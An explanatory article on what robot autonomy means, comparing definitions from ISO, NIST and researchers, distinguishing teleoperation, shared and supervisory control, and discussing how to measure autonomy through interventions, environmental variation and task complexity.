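# Robot Autonomy: What It Means, How It Relates to Human Control, and How Well Autonomous Robots Should Perform

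## Robots, tasks and the ways people control them

A robot is a programmed, motorized machine that moves itself or handles objects with some degree of autonomy. People usually call a robot autonomous if it does its work without a person steering it. Welding arms, robot vacuums, camera drones, driverless taxis and humanoids that load dishwashers are all robots, but they differ greatly in how much they leave for people to do.

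The definition of a robot is slightly reworded from *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), a draft list of standard terms by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It covers the control system (the hardware and software that govern the motors) as well as the moving parts. ISO puts a remotely operated arm that lacks some of these features in a related category, the "robotic device".

The operator is the person who starts, monitors, directs or stops a robot. Runtime is the period when the robot is doing its task, as opposed to when people design, program or train it. An intervention is anything a person does during runtime that changes what the robot does. Telling a robot to stop is an intervention, but watching it is not.

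### Sensing, deciding and acting

*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), describes an autonomous robot as working in a cycle of seeing, thinking and acting. For example, a drone following a cyclist through a wood collects raw readings from its cameras and other sensors. Its software turns these into information about the surroundings, such as that there is a cyclist ahead and a tree trunk to the right. Since one camera frame shows only what is in front of the lens at that instant, the software combines readings over time to estimate where the drone is and what is around it. It then uses that estimate to choose what to do next, such as passing the tree on the left.

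To carry out the choice, the drone's software works out a path that the drone can physically fly and converts it into commands for the rotors. A gust may push the drone sideways, so the software keeps comparing the drone's actual motion with the plan and correcting the difference. Engineers call this feedback, or closed-loop control. Each movement also changes what the cameras pick up, and the cycle begins again.

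In a real drone these steps run at the same time, but at different rates. Gammelli and colleagues give typical rates in hertz (Hz), or times per second. Object detection processes camera frames at about 30 Hz, while the three-dimensional map, which takes more computing, updates at about 2 Hz. The planner produces a new path at about 10 Hz. The flight controller runs at around 200 Hz, using motion sensors that may deliver 1,000 readings a second. A drone flying at 10 metres per second would travel 5 metres between map updates, so the planner also needs the more recent object detections to avoid anything that moves. For this reason Gammelli and colleagues prefer to picture the system as a graph in which each part runs at its own rate, using the latest information from the others.

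Household robots can have a similar structure. Figure's company announcement *Introducing Helix 02* describes a humanoid with a slow layer that interprets the scene and the request, a middle layer that sets targets for all the joints at 200 Hz, and a bottom layer that handles balance and contact at 1,000 Hz. All three layers are learned neural networks, whereas older robots would have had separate hand-written modules. Such designs blur the boundaries between seeing, thinking and acting, but Gammelli and colleagues point out that the robot still needs all of those abilities to some degree.

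The rates also limit what a person can control, because nobody can issue 200 corrections a second. Someone flying a drone with a joystick chooses its direction and speed while the flight controller keeps it stable, so even a robot under close human control usually does some of the work itself.

### What a person can settle

A person can decide four separate things about a robot's work: the goal, the plan, the individual movements, and whether the robot runs. For a driverless taxi, the goal is the passenger's destination, the plan includes the route and manoeuvres such as changing lanes, and the movements are turning the steering wheel and applying the brakes. The passenger normally chooses the destination but doesn't control any of the movements.

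Whether something is a goal or a step in a plan depends on the level of control being considered. *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) divides driving into four levels: strategic, tactical, operational and execution. The output of each level becomes the goal of the level below. For example, merging into the next lane is a step in the plan for whoever chose the route, but it is the goal for whatever controls the car's speed and position. A person who settles the plan in detail therefore also sets many small goals for the machine.

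A person can control when a robot starts and stops without controlling its route or movements. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a workshop report for the US National Research Council, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) treat starting and stopping as a separate mode of control, alongside normal operation, fault handling and maintenance. Stopping a robot doesn't always cancel its task. In what ISO calls a protective stop, the robot stops moving for safety but keeps its place in the program, which makes it easier to restart.

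### Control before and during runtime

People decide much of what a robot will do before it starts, traditionally by creating a task program, the set of instructions for a particular job. The methods in ISO's vocabulary include moving the robot's arm through the desired positions by hand, driving it through them with a hand-held control unit, and writing the program on another device to load later. An underlying control program defines the robot's basic capabilities, and only the manufacturer can modify this program after installation.

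People can also control a robot in advance by limiting its space and speed. A limiting device can confine an arm to part of its reach, and floor markers or boundaries in a stored map can similarly confine a wheeled robot. ISO's "reduced speed" function limits a robot arm to 250 millimetres per second. Engineers can also arrange the workplace so that the robot encounters few unexpected situations. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a welding robot that uses feedback to place its welds precisely, in a factory carefully laid out in this way.

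With robots that learn, training replaces much of the programming. The Spokesman-Review's *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes Fernando Flores, a "robot puppeteer" who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee to train humanoids. Figure trained the balance layer of its humanoid entirely in simulation, on more than 1,000 hours of human motion data. Training lets people influence what a robot will later do, but less exactly than programming an arm with a list of positions to pass through.

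Control during runtime includes steering a robot, approving or vetoing its actions, and stopping it. Steering determines the robot's movements. Approval lets a waiting robot go ahead, and a veto prevents something it was about to do. An operator can approve or veto actions from far away. For example, a driverless taxi might stop behind a parked lorry and wait for a remote worker's permission to go round it. This is remote assistance, which means giving a robot advice or permission from a distance while it continues to control its own movements.

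### Teleoperation, shared control and supervisory control

In teleoperation, a person controls a robot's movements moment by moment from a distance. ISO's examples are bomb disposal, space station assembly, underwater inspection and surgery. Housework is a newer one. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review report on Tau Robotics, a San Francisco startup whose humanoid cleaning robots have remote human pilots. For jobs such as making beds and folding laundry, a pilot performs the motions and sensors transmit them to the robot, which copies them.

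Teleoperation depends on the pilot's equipment. During the reporter's first cleaning, the robot stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up. Tau's cofounder Cornelia Weinzierl said heat had shut down the pilot's equipment. She also said the robot can already vacuum and mop without human help, so the same robot may be teleoperated for laundry but not for floors. Tau uses data from its cleanings to train later versions, so pilots help train future robots while controlling the current one.

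In shared control, a person and a robot both determine the robot's actions, at once or in turns. In a car with steering assistance, for example, the driver and the car's software both apply force to the steering wheel, and both forces affect where the car goes. Many researchers use the term only for simultaneous control and call taking turns "traded control". Abbink and colleagues, whose definition of shared control excludes trading, trace the distinction to Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank's work on undersea robots in the 1970s.

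Under traded control, an operator can safely look away if the robot recognises every situation it cannot handle and gives enough warning. Abbink and colleagues expect simultaneous control to work better where conditions change quickly, because the person stays involved and can feel what the machine is doing, but they concede that solid evidence for its advantage over trading is lacking. A later experiment, *Sharing but Not Caring* (2025), found similar outcomes for the two when people used a joystick to guide a simulated telepresence robot (a mobile machine through which someone can look around a distant place). In one condition they could press a button to take over from the autonomous driving, and in the other their input and the robot's jointly shaped its path.

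Under supervisory control, a person sets the task, watches, and steps in when needed, while the machine does the moment-to-moment work. William Ferrell and Sheridan introduced the idea in 1967, in a study of remote robots. The name comes from the resemblance to a boss who gives staff general directions, leaves them to work out the details, and receives summaries from them. Sheridan and Hennessy divide the supervisor's role into planning, instructing, monitoring, intervening and learning from the result. Their simplest example is a lift whose doors close automatically, but whose attendant can press the "door open" button on seeing another passenger coming.

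Supervision is intermittent, so one person can oversee several robots. It also overlaps with shared control. *Haptic Shared Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) uses the term "shared control" for systems in which the operator concentrates on high-level decisions while software helps a group of robots avoid obstacles and keep formation, though others could reasonably call that supervision.

### One table, cleared in three ways

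Suppose a household robot with two arms has to clear the rubbish from a coffee table that holds a paper cup, a banana skin, an empty bottle and today's newspaper. *RobotAgentBench* (2026), a set of test tasks for robots, includes a similar job, which counts as finished only when every designated item is inside the correct bin and no longer in the robot's grip.

Under teleoperation, the operator sits in another room, looks through the robot's cameras and moves a pair of hand controls. The robot's arms copy the movements. The operator decides that the newspaper is not rubbish, picks up the cup first because it is nearest, and judges how far to lower the gripper and when to close it. The robot's software only makes the rapid adjustments that keep the joints on course. If the operator leaves, the arms stay where they are.

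In shared control, software takes over some of the fine work. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026) tested this on tasks like inserting parts and turning screws. Participants were told to concentrate on coarse motions while a software "copilot" corrected small errors of position and angle. At the coffee table, the operator would swing the arm roughly towards the bottle and the software would line up the gripper with the bottle's neck. Neither would have produced the final movement alone. Either might also overrule the other. For example, the software could halt the arm before it hit a lamp, or the operator could pull it away from the newspaper.

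Under supervisory control, the operator can tell a robot to "clear the table" and then do something else. How much the robot has to work out for itself depends on the instruction. The *GR-3 Technical Report* (2025) describes tests in which a wheeled robot cleared a dining table. In some, the robot received one general instruction, "clean up the dining table", and had to do the whole job in a single run. In others, it received a series of smaller instructions, such as putting the paper cup into the rubbish bin, so the experimenters did the planning.

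A robot given a general request has to work out the steps itself. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated one method with a humanoid in a kitchen it had explored beforehand. A person asked it to gather the coffee bags and throw away the spoiled cartons. A large AI model that handles both images and language chose each step and the stored skill to carry it out, such as walking to a place, picking up an object or opening a drawer. When an action failed, the model received the result and could revise its next choice.

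The operator with the book still has something to do. The operator looks up, sees the robot lifting the newspaper and says "leave that", and the robot puts it back. The next evening, the operator tells it to "clear the rubbish, but leave the paper". This exchange includes all five of the supervisor's activities in Sheridan and Hennessy's account, and it takes the operator a few seconds.

All three methods can satisfy the RobotAgentBench rule, which concerns where the rubbish ends up, not who directed the arm. Whether the robot cleared the table autonomously depends on the definition of autonomy, and definitions differ on three relevant questions.

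Definitions of autonomy differ on how much human help a robot may have. ISO defines autonomy as performing intended tasks "without human intervention", while scales known as levels of autonomy rank systems by how the work is divided between person and machine. If a person tells a robot to "leave that", the robot could fail to qualify as autonomous under the ISO definition but only rank lower on such a scale.

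Some tasks require a robot to make no decisions. If someone placed the same cup on the same spot every evening, a robot could put it in the bin without help by repeating a fixed sequence of movements.

How well must an autonomous robot perform? A robot might clear the table every night with nobody in the room but break one bottle in three.

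## Autonomy as working without human intervention

ISO's 2021 vocabulary defines autonomy as the "ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention". The same words appear in ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Vocabulary* (2012) and in the draft revision of December 2025. ISO closed voting on the draft on 1 May 2026 but still lists it as under development, so the 2021 edition remains in force.

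A note to the definition allows for degrees of autonomy in a particular application. People can judge the degree by the quality of the robot's decisions and its independence from humans. The definition itself doesn't mention the quality of decisions. Its clause about "current state and sensing" matters mostly for machines that repeat a fixed motion.

### When a remote-controlled machine is not a robot

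ISO requires a robot to have "a degree of autonomy". An arm that handles radioactive material only by copying a remote operator's hand movements has none, so ISO would call it a "robotic device" rather than a robot. In 2012 this category covered machines that lacked either enough programmable axes or the necessary autonomy, and a teleoperated device was one of the examples. The 2021 edition widened it to any mechanism that uses robotic technology but lacks some characteristic of a robot. Its examples include a "teleoperated remote manipulator", a gripper on its own and an exoskeleton without motors.

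This differs from everyday usage, since people commonly speak of bomb disposal robots even when a person steers the machine the whole time. ISO also seems to contradict itself. Its definition of teleoperation refers to controlling a robot, but no one could teleoperate a robot if teleoperated machines were not robots.

ISO defines autonomy as an ability, and a robot can have an ability without using it. According to the draft, a mobile robot may have equipment for remote control in addition to operating autonomously. Tau's cleaning humanoid, which can vacuum without help, is therefore still a robot while a pilot uses it to fold laundry. If Tau removed the software that lets it work alone, the humanoid could become a robotic device, although someone who watched only the laundry folding would see no difference.

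ISO's vocabulary doesn't specify how much autonomy a machine needs to count as a robot. Most modern remote-controlled machines do something for themselves, such as holding a joint steady against a load. If that counts as an intended task, very few of them have no autonomy, and the category of robotic device shrinks to machines that simply copy their operators. If it doesn't, ISO needs to specify a minimum.

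### What other definitions add and drop

Jenay Beer, Arthur Fisk and Wendy Rogers reviewed earlier definitions of autonomy and proposed their own in *Toward a Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (2014). They define it as the extent to which a robot can sense its environment, plan from what it senses, and act to reach a task-specific goal "without external control". Either a person or the robot may set the goal.

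Their table of earlier definitions includes two from textbooks, Robin Murphy's *Introduction to AI Robotics* (2000) and George Bekey's *Autonomous Robots* (2005). Another comes from the *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2004), a collection of terms that Hui-Min Huang edited at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The table also includes Sebastian Thrun's definition, which concerns how much variation in its environment a robot can handle.

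| Definition | Part left to people | What the machine must do | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy (2000) | No recourse to an operator | Adapt to changes in its surroundings or in itself, and still reach its goal | Under all reasonable conditions |
| Huang (2004) | Operators assign the goals | Sense, analyse, communicate, plan, decide and act | None |
| Bekey (2005) | No external control | Operate in the real world | For extended periods |
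| ISO (2012 and 2021) | No intervention | Perform intended tasks, using its current state and sensing | None |
| Beer and colleagues (2014) | No external control, though people may set the goal | Sense, plan and act | Towards a goal specific to the task |

Murphy's definition requires a robot to cope with changes such as the lights going out or one of its parts breaking. A robot vacuum that stops when hair jams its brush would not meet it, unless a jammed brush falls outside "reasonable conditions". ISO's definition has no such requirement, so the vacuum has performed its intended task if it cleans the room without help on an ordinary day.

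Bekey adds a requirement about time but leaves out planning and goals. A machine that wandered aimlessly around a field for a month with nobody controlling it could qualify. Beer and colleagues would exclude it because it has no goal, but they don't require a robot to work for any particular length of time.

Huang's definition lists the abilities a machine needs to reach the goals it receives. It does not require independence from people, which it treats as a separate scale. NIST's expanded 2008 edition describes operations as autonomous if the machine receives a mission and accomplishes it "with or without further human-robot interaction". Only the "fully autonomous" mode excludes human intervention, and it also requires the machine to adapt to changing conditions. The household robot that puts the newspaper back when its owner says "leave that" could therefore be autonomous in NIST's sense,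 though not fully autonomous.

"External control" is also broader than "human intervention". Suppose a central computer in a warehouse controls where a hundred robots go and when they wait for each other. No person intervenes, so each robot can meet ISO's definition. Under Bekey's definition, or that of Beer and colleagues, whether each robot is autonomous depends on whether the central computer counts as part of it. ISO doesn't require all of a robot's control system to be on board. NIST's definition avoids this problem, at least for goals, by allowing another machine to assign them.

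Beer and colleagues come closest to combining the earlier definitions. They also treat autonomy as a matter of degree and divide it into ten levels. Their main addition to ISO's definition is planning. ISO's phrase "intended tasks" already implies some purpose, but its definition does not require the machine to work out a course of action.

Some definitions allow some human guidance. StandICT.eu's *IEEE SA P1872.2 Autonomous Robotics (AuR) Ontology Working Group* describes a project by the standards arm of the IEEE, an international engineering association. The project defines autonomy as the ability to do desired tasks in unstructured environments "without continuous explicit human guidance". This allows more human involvement than ISO's definition, since a person could give the robot an occasional instruction. It is also stricter about the environment, because a robot that could work only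 in a carefully arranged factory would not qualify.

### How researchers use the word

Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, examined what human-robot interaction researchers mean by autonomy. They searched two conferences and two journals for publications up to July 2023 with "autonomy", "autonomous" or a related word in the title, abstract or keywords. After excluding 262 items such as videos and extended abstracts, they had 500 full papers. Four researchers classified 40 of these together to agree on a procedure. One researcher then classified each remaining paper, asking the others about ambiguous cases.

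Of the 500 papers, 235 defined autonomy, but only 98 did so explicitly. The other 137 implied a definition, for example by contrasting an autonomous robot with one under an operator's control. Of the 235 definitions, 178 (76%) concerned what Kim and colleagues call operational autonomy, the degree to which a robot does its task without human intervention during runtime.

Another 238 papers used the word only as a label, as in "autonomous vehicle". Of the remaining 27 papers, 16 mentioned robot autonomy only when summarising earlier research, and 11 discussed only the autonomy of people.

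These figures make operational autonomy the dominant meaning among papers that define the term, but those 178 papers are only 36% of the collection. Kim and colleagues assumed that autonomy had the same meaning, if any, in the papers that used it as a label. That is plausible for "autonomous vehicle", which usually means one that travels without a human operator, but they didn't test the assumption. A survey of papers on motion planning might also give different proportions, since people who study human-robot interaction have a particular reason to think about operators.

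Leaving "autonomy" undefined can make findings hard to compare. Kim and colleagues cite one study in which greater robot autonomy increased people's trust and another in which it reduced trust. They suggest that the two results are compatible. The first study appears to have measured autonomy by the level of human intervention, and the second by the robot's cognitive abilities.

### What counts as an intervention

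ISO's draft vocabulary has no entry for "intervention", though its definition of autonomy depends heavily on the word. The draft also uses the word inconsistently. It defines autonomy as working without "human intervention", but a robot in "autonomous mode" only has to accomplish its mission without "direct human intervention". The draft doesn't explain what indirect intervention would be.

NIST defines intervention as an unanticipated action or input by a person that is needed to complete a task. It distinguishes this from the interaction that designers plan for. The difference is important in several of the cases below.

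#### Someone presses start

Pressing start and walking away is not an intervention on any of these accounts. Starting the robot is part of an operator's normal role, and it happens before runtime begins. ISO's example of autonomous mode is a service robot waiting for a command. In NIST's account of autonomous operation, someone has likewise given the machine its mission.

However, this settles the case only when the task is clear. If someone tells a household robot to put the cup in the bin, then the bottle, then the banana skin, the robot may complete each task without intervention. But it hasn't cleared the table without intervention, because a person kept telling it what to do next. Kim and colleagues make a similar distinction for robot vacuums. They say a vacuum has full operational autonomy when it cleans an assigned area by itself, but if its owner carries it from room to room, they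 regard cleaning the house as shared between person and robot.

If autonomy means working without human intervention, a manufacturer could make almost any machine sound autonomous by choosing a small enough task. A drone under joystick control holds its angle without help between stick movements, but few people would call its flight autonomous. The definition therefore needs to name a task, preferably one that the user would recognise as the machine's job.

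#### The robot asks for help

Suppose a delivery robot without arms reaches a lift and asks someone nearby to press the button. By ISO's definition, the robot hasn't made the trip autonomously, because a person had to act, even though the robot recognised its own limitation and found a way round it. The robotics researcher Manuela Veloso uses "symbiotic autonomy" for robots whose behaviour includes asking people for help, and Kim and colleagues place this under shared autonomy.

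Under NIST's definition, however, pressing the lift button for the robot is not an intervention, because the designers expected the robot to need help with lifts and the press is part of the planned interaction. A robot that needs help at every lift could therefore finish the day with no interventions, while one that needs rescuing from an unexpected hole once a year would have one intervention that year. The definition is useful for finding failures that designers did not foresee, but it is a poor guide to how much a robot depends on people. The same problem arises with remote assistance, because a driverless taxi company may plan for its staff to answer requests from the taxis.

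NIST requires a fully autonomous machine to adapt to conditions without human intervention, yet its description of adapting includes stopping or hovering until an operator gives further instructions. Stopping may be the safest response, but a robot that can't continue until it receives instructions has not completed its task alone.

A household robot might ask whether today's newspaper is rubbish, as a human cleaner might on the first day. Better cameras or planning software wouldn't necessarily settle this, because the answer depends on what the owner wants. ISO's clause doesn't distinguish this question from a request to free a trapped wheel. To treat the two differently, a definition would have to exempt answers that only clarify the goal. The exemption would need limits, because a robot that asked about every object on the table would be leaving most of the decisions to its owner.

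#### A bystander moves an obstacle

If an intervention is any act that changes what a robot does during runtime, then moving a chair out of its way counts, whether the person meant to help or just wanted to sit down. Stepping off the kerb in front of a driverless taxi also counts. This broad definition is useful for describing what happened, but as a test of autonomy it would disqualify almost every robot that works among people.

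ISO's clause refers to human intervention in general, so it leaves open whether bystanders' actions count. Kim and colleagues define operational autonomy by the operator's involvement and list bystanders, like the wind, as environmental factors. NIST gives bystanders a separate role, with pedestrians and traffic police as examples. Both approaches allow a robot to respond to the people around it without losing its autonomy.

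Ignoring help from bystanders altogether would overstate a robot's autonomy, though. If the delivery robot is stuck behind the chair until a passer-by moves the chair, it needs a person just as much as if its operator had to help. The part of NIST's definition about what a task requires helps distinguish this from a case where the robot would have gone round the chair anyway and moving the chair was only a convenience.

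Traffic police are different because responding to them is part of driving. A driverless taxi that recognises an officer's signal and stops hasn't handed over the driving, any more than a human driver would have. If the taxi can't interpret the signal and a remote worker has to, that help counts against its autonomy. To settle these cases, the clause needs a description of the task that includes the people a robot should expect to meet, and a test of whether the robot could have finished without the help.

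#### A person swaps the battery

A person who changes a robot's battery keeps it working but doesn't tell it what to do. Kim and colleagues treat this kind of help separately. They use "energetic autonomy" for a robot's ability to keep going without outside help with its energy supply, as with a drone that can recharge itself to fly indefinitely. A drone that needs someone to change its batteries might still navigate and avoid obstacles by itself.

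Whether a battery swap also counts as an intervention depends largely on when it happens. If someone changes a robot mower's battery overnight, the job is over and the swap falls outside runtime. If the battery runs out halfway across the lawn, the mower can't finish without help. Kim and colleagues regard human help as external even when the robot needs it, as with a broken wheel, and the same reasoning would apply to a flat battery during a job.

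A claim that a robot is autonomous should therefore specify a length of time as well as a task. The mower may be autonomous for one cut of the lawn but not for a whole summer, because someone has to clean it and replace its blades. Bekey refers to "extended periods" but doesn't say how long they must be. A household might want its robot to work without help for a week, while the operators of an underwater robot that no one can reach might need it to do so for months.

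#### An airbag inflates

An airbag meets ISO's definition of autonomy because it performs its intended task based on sensing and without human intervention. Sensors detect the sudden deceleration of a crash, a controller determines whether the crash is severe enough to deploy the bag, and the bag inflates before the driver could react. People rarely call airbags autonomous, even though airbags need less human help than most household robots do.

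An airbag may not count as a robot, since it doesn't move itself or handle objects in the usual sense. That would explain why people don't call it an autonomous robot, but ISO's definition of autonomy, taken separately, still applies to it.

Beer and colleagues' definition requires planning, which is a better reason to exclude the airbag. An airbag has one main response and doesn't work out a sequence of actions. But the boundary isn't sharp. The controller has to distinguish a serious crash from a pothole, and some airbags adjust how forcefully they inflate to suit the person in the seat. Someone could call either of these a small decision. To exclude the airbag, a definition has to specify how much a machine must work out for itself, and the phrase "without human intervention" doesn't specify that.

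## Whether repeating a fixed task counts as autonomy

A welding arm that has repeated one weld for ten years without help is automated. It is also autonomous if the word means running without human help, but not if it means deciding things the designers left open, because engineers settled every movement in advance. The second meaning is more useful here, since "automated" already implies that a machine does the work. But repetition alone doesn't rule out autonomy in either sense. A robot that folds shirts all day may have to work out how to fold each one.

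Automation means having a machine do work that a person did or could do, whether or not the machine makes decisions. *Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from bidt, a Bavarian institute that studies digitalisation, applies "automated" to activities and "autonomous" to systems. On that usage, welding is automated when a robot arm does it, but this doesn't settle whether the arm is autonomous. ISO's phrase "based on current state and sensing" doesn't settle it either, because even an arm that plays back recorded positions measures its joint angles.

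### The case for counting it

The argument for counting a repeated fixed task as autonomy starts from ordinary usage. In *Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft*, Baker, Wojcik and Phillips (2025) observe that people mainly think of an autonomous machine as one that can function with little or no human intervention. The welding arm needs no intervention while it welds, so it is autonomous at that job. Autonomy comes in degrees, so the arm can be autonomous without being as autonomous as a driverless taxi. Baker and colleagues describe a sliding scale that runs from "pure automation of repetitive tasks" to complete autonomy.

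Baker and colleagues find autonomy in very simple devices, such as a switch in a spacecraft's electrical circuit. A controller that opens or closes the switch on command, and checks that it has moved, is only a control loop. If engineers add a current sensor and a rule that opens the switch when the current gets too high, they call the addition an autonomy loop. It responds to the switch's surroundings, in this case the current, and sends commands to the control loop.

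Their solar panel example shows why they separate the two loops. A motor keeps turning the panels towards the position that produces the most current. When the spacecraft passes into the Earth's shadow, no position produces any current, but the control loop would keep searching. An autonomy loop that has information about the shadow can lock the panels in place until the sunlight returns.

However, the sliding scale doesn't fit the first premise. If it measured only independence from people, the welding arm would be near the top. Baker and colleagues put repetitive work at the bottom because their scale measures how far a machine can go beyond its design and the knowledge its makers gave it. By that measure, the arm has very little autonomy, and possibly none, since the bottom of the scale could be zero.

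If autonomy means only independence from people, the arm is highly autonomous, but so are airbags and washing machines. Autonomy in this sense is also separate from sophistication, as the University of Reading points out in its online course *Begin Robotics*. NASA's space arm needs direct input from a person, while some simple toys only need switching on. If autonomy instead means independence from the machine's design, the arm scores very low, and the disagreement with the strict view is mostly about whether to call such a low score "autonomy".

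### The case against counting it

On the strict view, a machine is autonomous only if it can deal with situations that nobody could list in advance. The argument is that machines have long worked without people. bidt mentions fire alarms and airbags. If working without people were enough for autonomy, the word would mean little more than "automatic".

According to Gammelli and colleagues, some robots need this ability because their designers can't specify a response to every situation and a person can't always be there to help. Driverless cars, delivery robots and drones meet new situations and unexpected combinations of tasks and constraints, so they have to decide what to do while running. A welding arm in a carefully arranged factory has few such decisions to make. Gammelli and colleagues treat autonomy as a subset of automation, distinguished by active decision-making. A driverless taxi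 is both automated and autonomous, but the welding arm is only automated.

The German academy of science and engineering, acatech, took a similar position in a 2017 report that bidt quotes. The report reserves "autonomous" for systems that can reach a predetermined goal independently and in a way suited to the situation, "without human control or detailed programming". The arm works without human control, but it doesn't meet this definition because it needs detailed programming.

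The programming condition concerns how engineers built the machine rather than what it can do. If engineers wrote rules for one parcel-sorting robot and trained another on examples, only the trained robot would clearly meet acatech's condition, even if both moved identically. Gammelli and colleagues avoid this problem by including both hand-designed and learned methods in their account of autonomy.

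bidt adds that even the developers of an autonomous system can't always predict its behaviour. That may be a common result of leaving decisions to a machine, but it makes a poor test. An arm with a loose joint is also hard to predict.

A more serious difficulty is deciding what counts as a situation the designers did not specify. The designers of a robot vacuum have never seen the flat it will clean, but they may have written a rule for what to do when it bumps into something. Such a rule would cover a collision with a chair leg they had never seen. Whether a situation counts as new therefore depends on how much detail is used to describe it. Even the welding arm's situations are all new if described in enough detail, while a driverless taxi's can be described so broadly that it only ever meets "road users" and "obstacles".

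One way to distinguish autonomy from repeating a fixed task is to ask whether the designers could have specified the right movements in advance. The welding arm's designers did so, but the vacuum's designers would have needed a plan of the flat that included the shoes someone left in the hall that morning. This test leaves borderline cases, but it explains why people tend to put the two machines in different categories.

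Others allow both meanings. *Dynamic Robot Autonomy*, a paper on robots that work in teams with people, distinguishes four notions of robot autonomy and notes that one robot can fit all four. One notion requires the robot to make decisions in pursuit of its goals, so it must represent those goals internally in some way. The paper treats this notion as close to human autonomy and essentially different from the other three.

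### Leaving behaviour open before runtime

Kim and colleagues treat the issue as a matter of degree, using "non-deterministic autonomy" for the extent to which people have not specified a robot's behaviour before runtime. Their example is a robot that has to reach a destination. If it is told to go forward one metre, turn left and go forward another metre, it has little autonomy of this kind. If it is told only to reach the destination, it has much more, because it can choose a route and change it on the way. Of the 235 definitions in their review, 18 were of this kind.

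The term "non-deterministic autonomy" is slightly misleading. In computing, a deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input. Many route planners are deterministic, but they could still give a robot a lot of non-deterministic autonomy because nobody chose the route in advance. A robot that turned left or right at random would be unpredictable but no better at reaching its destination.

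Kim and colleagues admit it is unclear how to measure this kind of autonomy. They suggest counting the "if" statements in the robot's code, looking at the variety of environments it might work in, or assessing how sophisticated its method of choosing actions is. But they object to all three because the programming would still determine what the robot did in any given context.

Another problem with counting "if" statements is that a learned neural network may contain very few of them, however flexibly it behaves. The variety of environments a robot can handle is a more promising measure because researchers can test it without examining the code.

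### Measuring autonomy by changing the environment

Thrun had already proposed a similar measure in 2004 for his definition of autonomy as the ability to handle variation in the environment. Researchers can compare how much the environment varies with the average time between the robot's failures and other measures of its performance.

Suppose an engineer shifts the parts under the welding arm by 1 millimetre, then 5, then 20, and records how long the arm runs at each distance before it spoils a weld. An arm that follows a fixed path might run for months with the parts in their usual place but miss every seam when they are shifted by 5 millimetres. An arm that uses a camera to locate the seam might still work when they are shifted by 20. Both arms do the same job equally often, but the second has more autonomy by Thrun's definition because it can accommodate more variation.

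Thrun's example was a robot that guided visitors round a museum. In an empty building it could have followed the same path every time, much as an industrial robot repeats its movements. But visitors kept getting in the way, so it had to find detours. The robot needed more autonomy because of the crowd, although the tour was the same.

Arranging the workplace therefore reduces the autonomy a job requires. Thrun mentioned robots programmed in advance with where to find each part and where to put it, and driverless factory vehicles that follow wires or painted lines on the floor. He considered such preparation a key to the commercial success of industrial robots. Factory owners usually want reliable welds, and preparation helps by leaving the robot fewer decisions to get wrong.

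Thrun's approach is hard to apply when a robot handles one kind of variation well and another badly, because a misplaced part, a dim light and a crowd of visitors have no common unit. A robot's physical design can also let it handle variation without making decisions. A gripper with soft fingers, for example, may pick up apples of many sizes by closing in exactly the same way each time.

The test also has to exclude human help. A teleoperated robot could cope with a very varied environment, but much of that ability would be its operator's. Tolerance of variation therefore works better as an addition to a measure of independence from people than as a replacement for it.

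### What makes a job complex

People sometimes call a robot autonomous if it can do complex tasks; bidt, for instance, refers to tasks of "greater complexity". A task can be complex because it has many steps, because the surroundings vary, or because the results of an action are hard to predict. These kinds of complexity don't all require the same abilities.

A computer-controlled milling machine may make thousands of cuts to turn a block of metal into an engine part. If each block is the same and sits in the same place, engineers can program the entire sequence in advance. Gammelli and colleagues list such machines among the established examples of automation. Adding another thousand cuts would lengthen the program without giving the machine any more decisions to make.

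Taking one bolt out of a bin is a much shorter job, but if the bolts lie at different angles, the robot has to find one it can reach and work out how to grip it. A stored list of positions won't help, because the next bolt will be somewhere else.

Suppose a robot has to pull a sleeve out of a heap of laundry. Even with an excellent view of the heap, it may be unable to tell what else will come out with the sleeve, so it has to pull a little, look at the result and adjust its next movement. The robot could follow a perfectly predictable method for handling this uncertainty about the laundry, which makes the case different from bidt's point that developers may be unable to predict the robot.

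### Rating people, mission and environment separately

NIST's ALFUS framework addresses part of this problem by rating a machine on three axes: human independence, mission complexity and environmental complexity. The volume that sets out the ratings came out in December 2007, after workshops with US government agencies and their contractors. They first called the central idea "levels of autonomy" but later renamed it "contextual autonomous capability".

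NIST justifies the additional scales with the example of a washing machine. The machine needs no human interaction during a wash, but NIST doesn't think this alone should give it a high level of autonomy. The framework isn't entirely consistent, since it also equates "level of autonomy" with human independence alone, which would give the washing machine a high rating. NIST also asks whether an ant has the same level of autonomy as a fully autonomous vehicle. It suggests that both might reach the highest level of independence but differ in the complexity of their missions and environments.

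A robot's independence from humans depends partly on how much of the mission an operator spends interacting with it. NIST also considers how much of the plan people made beforehand, the operator's workload, and the kind of instructions the operator gives. Assigning a whole mission leaves more to the robot than choosing its route, which leaves more than controlling its motors.

Mission complexity includes the number of subtasks and decisions, the need to work with other machines, the ability to plan during the mission, and precision. Drilling a hole to a tight tolerance is harder than drilling a rough one, even if neither requires choosing where to drill. A high rating on this scale therefore doesn't always mean that the machine has to make many decisions.

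NIST proposes measuring environmental complexity by dividing the number of choices open to a robot by the number that would work. In the middle of a flat, empty field, every direction works, so the result is 1. If a robot had 20 possible moves and only two were safe, the result would be 10. If none would work, the complexity would be infinite.

This ratio leaves out how hard it is to carry out a correct choice. NIST notes that a railway and a tunnel through rubble could both have a ratio of 1, although the tunnel is much harder to get through. It therefore suggests rating difficulty separately. A bridge only 5% wider than the vehicle, for example, would be "highly restrictive".

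NIST allows people to combine the three scores into one but warns that the result is probably too simple. In its example, three designs score 5, 5 and 5; 2, 5 and 8; and 7, 2 and 6 for mission, environment and independence. Each design's scores add up to 15, so someone choosing among the designs would learn almost nothing from the total. The second design needs little help with a simple mission, while the third handles a harder mission in easier surroundings.

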